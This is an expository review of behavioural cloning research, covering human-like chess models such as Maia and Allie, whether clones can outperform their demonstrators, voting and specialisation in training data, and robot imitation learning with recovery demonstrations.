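The newest model in the Maia series is more accurate, but mostly for strong players. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which represents each of the 64 squares separately and has 79 million parameters. On a test set of 884,049 positions, it matched 57.1% of human moves. Allie matched 55.9% with search, Maia-2 matched 52.0%, and the original Maia, using the network nearest to each player's rating, matched 51.6%.

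Most Lichess games involve players of middling skill, so training on all of them equally would favour those players' habits. Monroe and colleagues sorted games into 22 rating bins, from below 600 to above 2600, and resampled them so that each bin contributed about equally. Like Allie, Maia-3 represents a rating k as a blend of two learned lists of numbers, but its scale runs from 0 to 5000:

$$e_k = \frac{5000-k}{5000}\,e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\,e_{\text{strong}}$$

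A rating of 1500 is thus 70% "weak" and 30% "strong". The scale lets the model interpolate between neighbouring ratings instead of treating each band as a separate category. It also lets users request ratings that no human has, though the data contain no games showing how such a player would move.

For players at low and intermediate ratings, accuracy levelled off at around 50%. Monroe and colleagues attribute this to how much weaker players' moves vary, even though the moves are fairly simple. If a group's most popular move in a position accounts for half of its choices, no model can match more than half of them with a single prediction. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting their moves requires a better understanding of the position, so a larger model helps more. Maia-3's largest gains over earlier models without search, up to about five points, were for very strong players.

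*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a smaller model trained on 117 million games. Its accuracy rose from 49.5% for players rated below 1100 to 57.4% for those rated 1900 to 1999. Kumar S says that the model, like all earlier models of human chess, predicts too few blunders because they are rare and carry little weight in training.

This explanation is only partly right, because a well-trained clone gives even rare moves their true probability. Blunders disappear when the clone always plays its most likely move. Sampling moves from its probabilities should bring blunders back at roughly the human rate, if the clone's input contains what made people blunder.

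### Mistakes when the clock runs down

Remaining time is one such input, and most of these models lack it. The Maia models also exclude positions with less than 30 seconds on the clock from their training data. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two versions of a 23-million-parameter model on the same games. One received both players' remaining time, the game's time limits and how long the last eight moves had taken. The other received no information about time.

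People's moves lost an average of 60 centipawns when they had more than half of their time left and 136 when they had less than 5%, which is nine seconds in a three-minute game. So the same player plays much worse in time trouble, and a model that takes only ratings into account has to average over both conditions.

Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves from models with and without a clock. The model without one played too weakly when people had plenty of time and too strongly when they had little. In severe time trouble, its moves were on average 14.9 centipawns better than people's. The model with a clock stayed within a few centipawns of people throughout, and differed by 1.4 in severe time trouble.

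The positions also change as time runs out, so the researchers repeated the test with the positions held fixed. The table gives blunder rates in positions where people had less than 5% of their time left.

| Who chose the move | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| The human players | 11.6% |
| Model with the real clock | 11.4% |
| Model without a clock | 9.5% |
| Model with a clock that showed plenty of time | 9.0% |

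Changing only the time inputs raised the model's blunder rate from 9.0% to 11.4%, close to the human rate. With plenty of time on its clock, the model still made almost four-fifths as many blunders, so the clock accounts for only part of the errors in these positions.

These results show that a sampled clone can blunder about as often as the people it copies. They do not show that it does so at each rating, because the blunder rates combine players rated from 1200 to 2500. A clone could also match the overall rate while blundering in different positions from the players. The move-quality results come from one training run of each model, although the effect on move-matching accuracy appeared in three pairs of shorter runs.

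The clock had a smaller effect on move matching, raising accuracy by 0.7 points overall and by 2.5 points in severe time trouble. In Otter, which learned from slower games, information about the time raised accuracy by 2.4 points overall. Dziwniel and Lu also trained a 79-million-parameter model with a clock and compared it with Maia-3. Their model was 4.9 points more accurate in severe time trouble, but only 0.4 points more accurate in the kinds of positions Maia-3 learned from. When they shuffled the clock information between positions, most of the advantage in time trouble disappeared.

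### A threat that the model encodes but does not act on

A clone can make a beginner's mistake because it fails to detect that a piece is under attack, or because it detects the attack and still chooses a move that loses the piece. Jiao and colleagues investigated this in Maia-2 by changing its rating input while keeping the position and the network's parameters fixed.

They found 2.28 million positions in which Maia-2 chooses a poor move at low ratings, switches to the engine's best move at some higher rating and does not switch back. They kept the 1.15 million in which its move at the lowest rating was a blunder. Maia-2 can find the best move in these positions, but does so only when the rating input is high enough.

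To find out what information the network holds, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one fact about the position from the network's internal numbers. They defined 172 such facts, or concepts, that a program can check on the board. One example is whether the opponent attacks the piece on a particular square more times than its owner defends it. Others include whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once and whether a bishop is pinned to its king. Each concept was present in half of its test positions, so guessing would be right half the time.

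The probes were about 96% accurate at every rating. The standard deviation of a concept's accuracy across the 11 rating inputs was typically only 0.57 percentage points. When Jiao and colleagues applied probes trained at the highest rating to the lowest, they were still about 93% accurate. The rating input changes the network's activations somewhat but does not remove the information about these concepts.

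The concepts were relevant to the mistakes. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-rating choice correctly handled at least one concept that the low-rating choice failed to address. For example, if a piece was under attack, the high-rating choice defended it or moved it away.

### Retraining the output layer

Information that a probe can extract might not be useful for choosing a move. To test this, Jiao and colleagues retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which contains 8.2% of the model's parameters and turns 1,024 internal numbers into a score for each possible move.

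The researchers trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts that had at least 500 suitable positions. The training data paired the network's internal activations at each of the 11 ratings with the best move. The researchers also tried an intervention that did not retrain Maia-2. They split part of the network's activity into 16,384 features, found the ones most closely linked to a concept and amplified them. The table shows the results on positions not used in training. The last two rows cover only the ratings at which the original model had not yet switched to the best move.

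| Measure | Original model | Amplified features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move found, ratings below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| Best move found, ratings 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Blunder rate | 52.5% | 32.1% | 8.0% |
| Moves that fail to address the concept | 93.7% | 48.6% | 4.1% |

The starting figure of 14.4% is low because the researchers selected positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating, so it is not a measure of how often the model finds good moves at low ratings in general. Amplifying randomly chosen features raised the figure only to 16.3%, so the effect of amplification depended on choosing features related to the concept.

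Retraining on the correct moves could improve the model's play only because the network's internal numbers already contained enough information to pick out the best move, since the output layer can only combine the numbers it receives. Jiao and colleagues also trained output layers using only the network's internal numbers at the highest rating. When they applied these layers at the lowest ratings, the model still found the best move 80.0% of the time.

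The result is narrower than the 82.8% may suggest, because each retrained output layer worked well only for its own concept. On positions involving other concepts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original from a rating of 1200 upwards. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that the layers learned to use particular concepts and did not simply improve at chess overall. Someone also has to know which concept matters in a position before choosing a layer, so the experiment did not turn the low-rated clone into a strong all-round player.

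The retraining shows that a different output layer could make good use of the low-rating information, but it doesn't show that the original output layer causes the blunders. In the original model, that layer is the same at every rating, and the rating enters earlier in the network.

### What a simulated beginner leaves out

Maia-2 can thus make a beginner's blunder while encoding a threat that a person making the same move may not have noticed. Its training rewards only correct predictions of moves, so it isn't trained to reproduce the beginner's lack of knowledge. Encoding the threat may even help the model predict which players will overlook it.

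This matters if a teacher uses such a model to work out what a student understands, because two players can make the same mistake and need different help. It also matters for testing what a model can do, because someone who saw Maia-2 play only at its lowest rating would underestimate it. Jiao and colleagues draw the same lesson for evaluating language models but did not test any.

The finding covers only what is visible on the current board. Many human mistakes come from failing to look several moves ahead, and none of the 172 concepts measures that ability. Tang and colleagues had earlier used probes to read Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position from Maia-2, and these worked better at higher ratings. Probes for simpler facts, such as whether the player could capture the opponent's queen, worked about equally well across ratings. A low rating may therefore weaken the model's encoding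 of who is winning but barely change its encoding of individual threats.

The result may also depend on training one model on players of every level. Maia-2 had to predict masters as well as beginners, so it needed to encode threats that masters respond to. The original Maia network for 1100-rated players learned only from games at that level, so it may encode less about threats those players regularly miss. Jiao and colleagues did not test that network.

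## Can a copy of weak players beat every one of them?

The original Maia network trained on games between 1100-rated players plays on Lichess as the bot maia1, where its rating is far above 1100. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues wrote in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every version of Maia plays above the level of its training games. They compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

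### The bots' actual ratings

The bot maia1 learned from players rated 1100 to 1199, but its own Lichess ratings, which are separate for each speed of play, were all higher. In late May 2024, Lichess rated it 1432 in blitz (games of a few minutes), 1513 in rapid and 1582 in classical, the slowest category. A few weeks later, its rating in bullet, the fastest category, was 1588. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) mentions an earlier blitz rating of 1487. Even at 1432, the bot should score about 84% against a player rated 1150.

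The bot built from 1900-rated players, maia9, doesn't fit the makers' statement. Lichess rated it at 1751 in rapid in May 2024 and 1644 in blitz in June, which is roughly 150 to 250 points below the players it copied. These ratings also depend on who chooses to play the bot. In the Allie tests, the same network performed well above 1900 against the strongest opponents.

The two bots may differ because weak players' mistakes vary more, so a committee removes more of them, or because playing without search is a bigger handicap at higher levels. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

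### The clean-up effect

Clones that outperform their teachers predate chess bots. The clean-up effect that Bain and Sammut reported in their autopilots also appeared with a simulated container crane, which moves a load on a swinging rope. Sammut (1996) reports in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* that clones of people who had learned to operate the crane outperformed their trainers.

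*Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) defines the clean-up effect as a clone outperforming the demonstrator it copies. Researchers had occasionally observed the effect in every task they had tried, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. But their methods did not guarantee a working clone from a given set of recordings.

Each of these clones learned from one person, but a pruned tree acts somewhat like a committee by combining that person's decisions. It groups many similar moments together and, if the actions are separate options, assigns them all the action the person chose most often. Successful clones don't always act more smoothly than their teachers, however. One of Bratko's clones balanced the pole well but changed the direction of its push about five times as often as the student it had learned from.

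### Why sampling cannot beat the best demonstrator

Zhang and colleagues gave this effect a stricter definition, which they call transcendence. A clone transcends its demonstrators if it earns a higher average reward than the best of them would earn in the same test situations:

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

Here f_i is the policy of demonstrator i, f̂ is the clone's policy, and R is the average reward. The clone must beat every demonstrator, not just the average one.

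Under the ideal assumptions described earlier, the clone learns the exact average of the k demonstrators' policies, because all of them contribute equally in every situation. Because expected reward is linear in the probabilities, a clone that samples its actions earns:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

This is the average-return theorem applied to single decisions, and an average can't exceed its largest member. To beat the best demonstrator, a clone must either act differently from its training data or learn from data that break one of the assumptions.

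Lowering the sampling temperature makes the copy choose its most likely actions more often. Zhang and colleagues proved that sampling beats the best demonstrator at every temperature below some threshold if and only if always choosing the most likely action does. Low temperatures therefore help in this sense only if the most popular actions are better, on average, than the best demonstrator's.

The simplest example has one demonstrator, who chooses at random with probability ρ and otherwise plays perfectly. Suppose ρ is 90% and one of 30 legal moves is best. The demonstrator plays the best move 13% of the time (10% on purpose and 3% by luck) and each of the others 3% of the time. The best move is still the most common, so a copy that always chooses the demonstrator's most common move plays perfectly. Real players' mistakes are not spread this evenly across the legal moves.

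### Scattered and shared mistakes

Two chess positions show how much the clone's success depends on the pattern of mistakes. In the first, 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% split evenly among ten wrong moves, 6% each. In the second, 44% find the best move and 56% play the same tempting wrong move. The table gives the clone's chance of playing the best move in each position.

| How the clone acts | Scattered mistakes | Shared mistake |
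|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 40% | 44% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 82% | 38% |
| Top-choice play | 100% | 0% |

The best move can win the vote without a majority. With ten equally popular wrong moves, it needs just over 9% of the votes. But adding more players doesn't correct a shared mistake. If 56% choose the wrong move and 44% choose the best one, a million more games from the same kind of player will leave that split unchanged.

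A real game contains both kinds of position. If these were the only two kinds and every mistake were equally harmful, top-choice play would beat sampling when more than about 42% of the positions were of the first kind. But some mistakes are worse than others, so one shared blunder that loses the queen can outweigh the benefit of avoiding several small slips.

### Three rating caps

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks similar to language models, with 50 million parameters, on Lichess games from January to October 2023. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. The networks received each game as text, one character at a time, without a picture of the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

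At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks reached a rating of around 1500, well above every player in their training data. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The third network didn't exceed its cap at any temperature.

Two details of the setup complicate the comparison between temperatures. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, so some of the gain from a low temperature may come from fewer illegal moves. The vote on moves is also only approximate, because the network picks the most likely next character. If 40% of players prefer a queen move and 30% prefer each of two knight moves, the network starts by writing N, for knight, even though the queen move is the most popular.

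### How reliable are the ratings?

The networks' ratings come from games against Stockfish, not against people of known rating. Zhang and colleagues first rated three levels of Stockfish at 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of 45 to 59 points, by having them play several hundred games against the Maia bots on Lichess. Each network then played 100 games against each level. An error in Stockfish's ratings would therefore shift the ratings of all three networks.

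Errors of this size would not change the result for the lowest cap. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues give that network a rating of about 1450 instead of 1500, which is still 450 points above the cap and corresponds to an expected score of 93%. The 1300 network's lead of about 200 points is also well outside the margins of error. An error of 50 points could determine whether the 1500 network counts as better than its best teachers.

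Other sources of error are less visible. The training caps use ratings that people earned against other people, while the test ratings come from games against an engine whose weak levels don't play like weak humans. Ratings also vary with the speed of play, and maia1's blitz and bullet ratings differ by 156 points. Finally, a cap applies to a player's rating at the time of the game, and a newcomer's rating may lag behind their skill.

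### A few positions matter most

A low temperature could improve play slightly in every position or a lot in a few. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000 network had played at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest of the three Stockfish levels. For each of the network's moves, they sampled 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and had Stockfish evaluate them all.

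The low-temperature moves raised the network's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8% to about 40%. The temperature made little difference in many positions but added more than five points in some. This fits a familiar pattern in weak players' games, where reasonable play ends in one serious blunder. If players blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders and leaves the ordinary moves mostly unchanged.

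The network also picked Stockfish's top move more often, in 29.6% of positions rather than 22.6%. If the players' mistakes had been uniformly random, as in the simple example, it would have picked that move nearly every time. Many of its other moves were probably fine, but many could also have been mistakes that the players share or errors that only the network makes.

### Does diversity explain the ceiling?

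Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 network didn't play above its rating cap because its players were too alike. In their view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes.

To measure diversity, they took positions that occurred more than 100 times in a million games from each dataset, about 3,000 positions per cap. They then calculated the entropy of the moves that people chose, scaled so that it is 0 when everyone plays the same move and 1 when all legal moves are equally popular:

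$$H = \frac{-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)}{\log_2 n}$$

Here p(a) is the share of players who chose move a, and n is the number of legal moves. Average entropy fell when the cap rose from 1000 to 1300 and fell again when it rose to 1500, as it must if the explanation is correct.

Entropy is only a rough guide to whether voting will help, because it counts variety among good moves as well as bad ones. With 30 legal moves, the scattered position above has an entropy of 0.60. If 56% of players chose one wrong move and the other 44% scattered over ten moves that included the best one, the entropy would be 0.50, but top-choice play would be wrong every time. The measure also leaves out most middlegame positions because they rarely recur.

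A simpler explanation, that the networks themselves were limited, fits the ratings equally well. All three were the same size, played without a board and did no search, and none was rated much above 1500. That may be about as well as such a network can play after this much training, however strong the players it learned from. Training larger networks on the same three sets of games would help show whether the limit comes from the data or the network.

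### How often do people make the same mistake?

Maia's predictions show that chess players share many of their mistakes. When a player made a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicted that exact move more than 25% of the time. CSSLab, the research group behind Maia, points out that blunders would be unpredictable if weak players mixed good moves with random ones. In one position that Anderson and colleagues show, the Maia networks predict that players choose a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of about 1500, so a committee of 1100-rated players would play it too.

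The same figure also shows why voting often works. In nearly three-quarters of those terrible blunders, the network's top choice was not the player's move, so playing the top choice would have avoided that blunder, though it might have been a different blunder.

Always playing a model's top choice still leaves a great many mistakes. Jiao and colleagues collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2's top choice at the lowest rating is a blunder.

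People share mistakes outside chess as well. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) compared how often three people were all wrong about the same item with how often their individual accuracy would predict if their errors were independent. They were all wrong 39 times as often as predicted when labelling images, and 2.7 times as often both when judging emotions in video clips and when forecasting events. For example, three independent labellers who were each wrong 5% of the time would all be wrong on one image in 8,000, and a rate 39 times as high is about one in 205. Three wrong people may still give three different answers, so these figures overstate how often a vote would fail.

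In the forecasting data, pairs of forecasters on the same team, who saw each other's predictions, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Receiving the same training made no difference. People may not have joined teams at random, so the link could have another cause, but it suggests that a group votes better if its members haven't seen one another's answers.

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on questions about Colombian law. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These were separate models, not demonstrators in one training set, but top-choice play has the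 same problem because it selects the answer favoured by the most demonstrators, whether or not they know the subject.

### When specialists supply the data

Specialists can correct one another's mistakes even when each knows only a small part of the game. Zhang and colleagues consider a group in which each member plays perfectly in a different part of the game and at random everywhere else. With ten specialists and 30 legal moves, one of which is best, the specialist who knows the position gives the best move a 10% share, and the other nine add 3% by guessing. Every other move gets 3%. A copy that always plays the most common move is therefore right in every part of the game, while each specialist alone finds the best move 13% of the time.

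This group still needs a low temperature because everyone contributes equally to every position. A clone can beat its best demonstrator without a lower temperature if most of each person's records come from positions they play well. Suppose a chess test draws equally from two openings. Player A finds the best move in 90% of positions from the first opening and 50% from the second, while player B finds it in 50% and 90%, so each would score 70%. If each player supplies 80% of the records for their stronger opening, the clone finds the best move 82% of the time in both openings (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%).

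The average-return theorem still holds. Both players also found the best move in 82% of the positions in their own records, because each mostly played their own strong opening. The clone beats them only on a test where each player is outside that opening half the time.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, proved that with two demonstrators, a and b, a sampling clone can beat both only if:

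$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big] > 0$$

Here r_x(f_a) is a's expected reward in situation x, and g(a | x) is the share of the records of x that come from a. So on average, the better demonstrator in a situation must also supply more of the records of that situation. In the example, the product is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, in both openings. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. It would also hold if A were better everywhere and supplied most of the data, but B's records would still keep the clone below A's level.

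### Voting and specialisation with invented facts

Abreu and colleagues tested both mechanisms on a large set of facts about invented people, places and things, which no language model could have learned elsewhere. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs these experts wrote.

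In the voting test, the experts' false beliefs were independent. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its top choice. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to that of the individual experts. Voting can therefore produce accurate answers from experts who are each wrong four times out of five, as long as they don't tend to make the same errors.

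Nonexperts often share misconceptions, however, so a second test gave the experts different specialities. An expert who was right about a subject with probability s wrote down a fact about it with probability:

$$p = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)$$

When α is 1, experts write about a subject only as often as they are right about it. When α is 0.8, they write at a fifth of the full rate even about subjects they know nothing about. If one expert in 100 knows a subject perfectly and the other 99 know nothing about it, then only about 5% of the sentences on it are correct.

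Abreu and colleagues varied α between 0.8 and 1, and accuracy rose steadily with it. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts. Real writers choose their subjects less carefully. A lawyer may write more about law than a layperson does, but laypeople greatly outnumber lawyers. This matters because the proof depends on who supplies the records in each situation.

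### Questions that no demonstrator could answer

Voting and specialisation both require somebody in the data to know the answer. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors by voting is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Abreu and colleagues describe how a model could also combine facts that different people know. For example, one person may know which city a writer comes from and another may know which country that city is in, while neither can name the writer's country.

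One experiment tested this with Llama 3.2, a language model with a billion parameters. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly, along with 80,000 examples that combined facts within one expert's speciality. It correctly answered 34% of questions that joined facts from two specialities, compared with 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rewording the single facts in more varied ways raised the result to 37%.

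When the model answered directly, it failed on about two-thirds of the questions, even though it had learned both facts it needed. Its accuracy rose to more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact first. Each step was then a question that one of the experts could answer, so the problem was again one of specialisation.

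## What is gained and lost by copying only the best demonstrators?

When ratings or results show who the strongest demonstrators are, copying only them can remove even mistakes so common that a majority vote would keep them, as long as only weaker demonstrators make those mistakes. But it leaves fewer records to learn from, covering fewer kinds of situation.

The price of a smaller dataset has a known upper limit. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives a bound, which Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020, on how far a clone falls short of the expert it copies:

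$$J_{\text{expert}} - J_{\text{clone}} \le c\,\min\left\{H,\ \frac{|S|H^2}{N}\right\}$$

Here J is the expected return, H is the number of steps in the task, |S| is the number of possible situations, N is the number of recorded attempts and c is a constant. Once N is large enough for the fraction to matter, doubling the number of attempts halves the limit, while doubling the length of the task quadruples it.

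Suppose a clone scores below the average of the demonstrators it copies, by 3,000 points divided by the number of attempts it is trained on. Suppose also that all the demonstrators together average 70 points and the best tenth average 85. With 1,000 attempts, a clone of everyone scores 67 (70 − 3), while a clone trained on the best tenth's 100 attempts scores only 55 (85 − 30). With 10,000 attempts, the clone of everyone scores 69.7 and the selective clone scores 82. The two score the same at 1,800 attempts, so copying only the best tenth helps only when there are more attempts than that.

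This example assumes that a mixed group is as easy to copy as a uniform one, but the robot experiments of Guo and colleagues contradict that. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies a clone that learns from a few expert records and a larger, cheaper set of worse ones. The paper proves that adding the worse records increases the clone's worst-case shortfall, but that in some special cases the clone does equally well or better with them.

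### Adding weaker operators to stronger ones

Mandlekar and colleagues tested this tradeoff using demonstrations from the six operators in the robomimic dataset. They trained memoryless clones, which choose each action from the current positions of the arm and the objects, and recurrent clones, which also use information from earlier steps. The table shows how often each kind succeeded on Square, the task of placing a nut over a rod.

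| Training set | Demonstrations | Memoryless clone | Recurrent clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better pair | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Better and worse pairs | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Better and okay pairs | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| All six operators | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| One experienced operator, recorded separately | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Adding the worse pair's 100 demonstrations made the memoryless clone 12 points worse and the recurrent one 7 points better. Keeping only the best two of the six operators would make the memoryless clone 6 points better and the recurrent one 12 points worse. Demonstration quality still mattered for both, since clones trained on 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator beat those trained on any mixture, even though they had 20 seconds to finish instead of 25.

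These success rates are higher than a user of the clones should expect. Mandlekar and colleagues tested each clone at 40 points during training, with 50 attempts each time, and reported the best of the 40 results, averaged over three training runs. If all 40 versions of a clone had a true success rate of 60%, luck alone would raise the best result to about 75%. When the researchers instead picked the version with the lowest loss on held-out data, or simply the last one, the success rate was 10% to 100% lower. This bias affects every row of the table, so it distorts comparisons between rows less than it distorts the success rates themselves.

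Each figure comes from three runs, so the recurrent clone's gain from 66.0% to 73.3% could be partly chance. But the recurrent clone also improved in the three other cases where the researchers added the worse pair's data: to the okay pair's data on Square, and to the better or the okay pair's data on the easier Can task. The memoryless clone did worse on both tasks when they added the worse pair's data to the better pair's, and slightly better when they added it to the okay pair's.

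Selection is much safer when it removes failures. In another test, a single operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one placing a can in the correct bin and one tossing it away. A recurrent policy trained to imitate all 200 succeeded 70% of the time. The same type of policy was almost perfect when trained on 100 good demonstrations of the same task, recorded separately.

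Automatic filters have also helped, so more data is not always better, even on similar tasks. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that policies cloned from filtered robomimic data performed better than those cloned from the full mixture, and almost as well as those cloned from data selected by known quality. In *Learning from the Best* (2026), policies trained on only 50 of 300 demonstrations of a two-armed task had a 16% higher success rate.

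### Why memory changes the result

Both clones in Mandlekar and colleagues' study could represent up to five alternative movements for the same view, so neither had to average conflicting actions into one. They differed mainly in memory.

The recurrent clone's memory covers up to half a second, which can show whether the arm is moving quickly or has just paused. When the gripper is a few centimetres from the nut, an experienced operator tends to be in the middle of a smooth approach, while an inexperienced one may be stopping to correct the angle. The positions alone can look identical, so a memoryless clone may switch between the two responses halfway. A clone that uses the recent motion can continue in the same style. The worse pair's data then add new situations to its training without disturbing its behaviour in the middle of a good approach.

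Memory helped more when the data came from more people, which fits this account. It raised success on Square by about 5 points with data from the single experienced operator and by about 25 with data from all six. But Mandlekar and colleagues did not check whether the recurrent clone distinguishes between operators, and it may have gained from memory in other ways.

Memory does not always help. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) describes models trained to imitate people playing StarCraft II, a strategy video game. A recurrent model, which has memory, won 70% of its games against a built-in computer opponent, while a memoryless one won 84%. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, matched the memoryless model and overtook it only after twice as much training.

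### Recoveries that experts rarely show

When the inexperienced robomimic operators had to grasp the nut a second time, they showed how to recover from a missed grasp. Skilled demonstrators provide few such examples.

The newsletter Understanding AI retells a case from Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*. Stéphane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a network to play the racing game SuperTuxKart by imitating him. Even after training on hours of his play, it struggled to stay on the track. The network inevitably made small mistakes, but the recordings did not show how to recover from them because, as Christian explains, "an expert almost never gets into trouble". Waymo (2018) had the same problem with a self-driving network that could not recover after drifting off course on a curved road. Rather than have expert drivers climb kerbs for practice,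 the company synthesised bad situations for training.

Recoveries are rare in ordinary robot data too. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found recoveries in only 3.68% of episodes.

In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this omission on a real robot performing four tabletop tasks, including stacking cubes and putting a brush into a cup. Each clone made 80 attempts from a normal start and 80 from a state where something had already gone wrong.

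| Training data | Success from a normal start | Success from a failed state |
|---|---|---|
| 50 successful robot demonstrations | 37.5% | 0% |
| The same, plus 300 successes by human hands | 45.0% | 0% |
| The same 50, plus 300 recoveries by human hands | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| The same 50, plus 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |

Adding 300 successes produced no recoveries. The comparison is uneven because these were recordings of human hands, and even 300 recoveries by hand helped little. The large improvement came from 50 recoveries on the robot itself. Once the clone had those, the choice of hand recordings mattered much less. Recovery reached 65.0% with 300 added successes and 71.2% with 300 added recoveries, a difference of five attempts out of 80. When Ge and colleagues added a part to the network that detects when a recovery is needed, the same data gave 85.0%.

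Hu and colleagues compared recoveries with additional expert demonstrations, using equal amounts of recorded human control. A person watched the robot work and took over when failure seemed near, first moving the arm back to a familiar position and then completing the current stage of the task. When the task was putting a shirt on a hanger, this method needed at most half as much human data as full expert demonstrations to reach the same performance. With five hours of data, the robot succeeded in 78.3% of attempts. An earlier system from another laboratory had reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of expert demonstrations.

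Part of this advantage may come from the robot's own successful runs, which were added to the training set without counting towards the budget. The version with recoveries also did better than a more similar method, which records human takeovers but doesn't require the person to back up first. Backing up is useful because it allows another try. If a robot has a 60% chance of inserting the hanger and can always back out of a failure, three tries raise its chance to 94%.

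A filter that keeps only the fastest demonstrations would discard many of these recordings, because moving backwards delays the task. It could also discard rare strategies. In *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (2026), the winning entry in a robotics competition, one stage of a stacking task requires the robot to hold two blocks in the air at once, and only one of the 141 demonstrations shows this. If a filter dropped that recording for being slow or clumsy, the clone would have no example of it to learn from.

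### The limits of recovery data

Demonstrations of recovery can come from disturbing the scene instead of from demonstrators' mistakes. For *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026), operators packed objects in a simulation while disturbances changed the scene, and they continued from the resulting state. In one selected example, a policy cloned from standard demonstrations put a box into a tray but never returned to it after it came out. Starting from the same state, a policy cloned from the disturbed demonstrations packed the box.

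Recovery data also has a drawback, since a clone can learn to recover when nothing is wrong. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), clones trained on corrections made after a mistake performed 214 unnecessary recoveries over 120 successful attempts, while clones trained on earlier, preventive corrections performed 21 over the same number of successful attempts.

Long training can reduce the need for recovery data. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry whose demonstrations contained almost no recoveries. Adding scripted recoveries raised a cloned policy's success at turning on a radio from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. But the main policy closed most of that gap without them as it trained for longer.

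### Luck in the scores

The best of 40 test results overstates a clone's ability, and the best scores in a group of people overstate theirs in the same way. Someone at the top of a list is usually both skilled and lucky. If skill and luck are independent and both follow a bell curve, a person's expected skill is:

$$E[\text{skill}\mid\text{score}] = \mu + \rho\,(\text{score}-\mu), \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2/n}$$

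Here μ is the group's average, σ_s is the standard deviation of true skill, σ_n is the standard deviation of the luck in one score, and n is the number of scores averaged for each person. The reliability, ρ, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from skill. A person's expected skill is closer to the group's average than their score is, an effect called regression to the mean.

Suppose skill has a standard deviation of 10 points and luck has one of 20. If each person has one score, the reliability is 0.2, and the top 1% score about 60 points above average but are only about 12 points above average in skill. If each person's scores are averaged over 20 attempts, the reliability rises to 0.83, and the top 1% score about 29 points above average, of which about 24 are skill. With perfect knowledge of everyone's skill, the top 1% would be about 27 points above average in skill.

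Better measurement can therefore help more than stricter selection. Ranking demonstrators by the mean of 20 scores each and keeping the top 10% gives a group about 16 points above average. That group is better than the top 1% ranked on a single score each, and it leaves ten times as many people to learn from.

The formula is for selecting people, but an engineer may prefer to select single attempts. An attempt may score high because an average operator performed unusually well that day, and then the recording is worth copying. But if the operator faced an easy starting position or a weak opponent, the high score is poor evidence that the actions were good.

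### A million games of StarCraft

AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program by the AI company DeepMind, went through a stage of pure imitation before it learned from playing. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues chose its training games using player ratings from the game company Blizzard, whose rating scale is similar to Elo.

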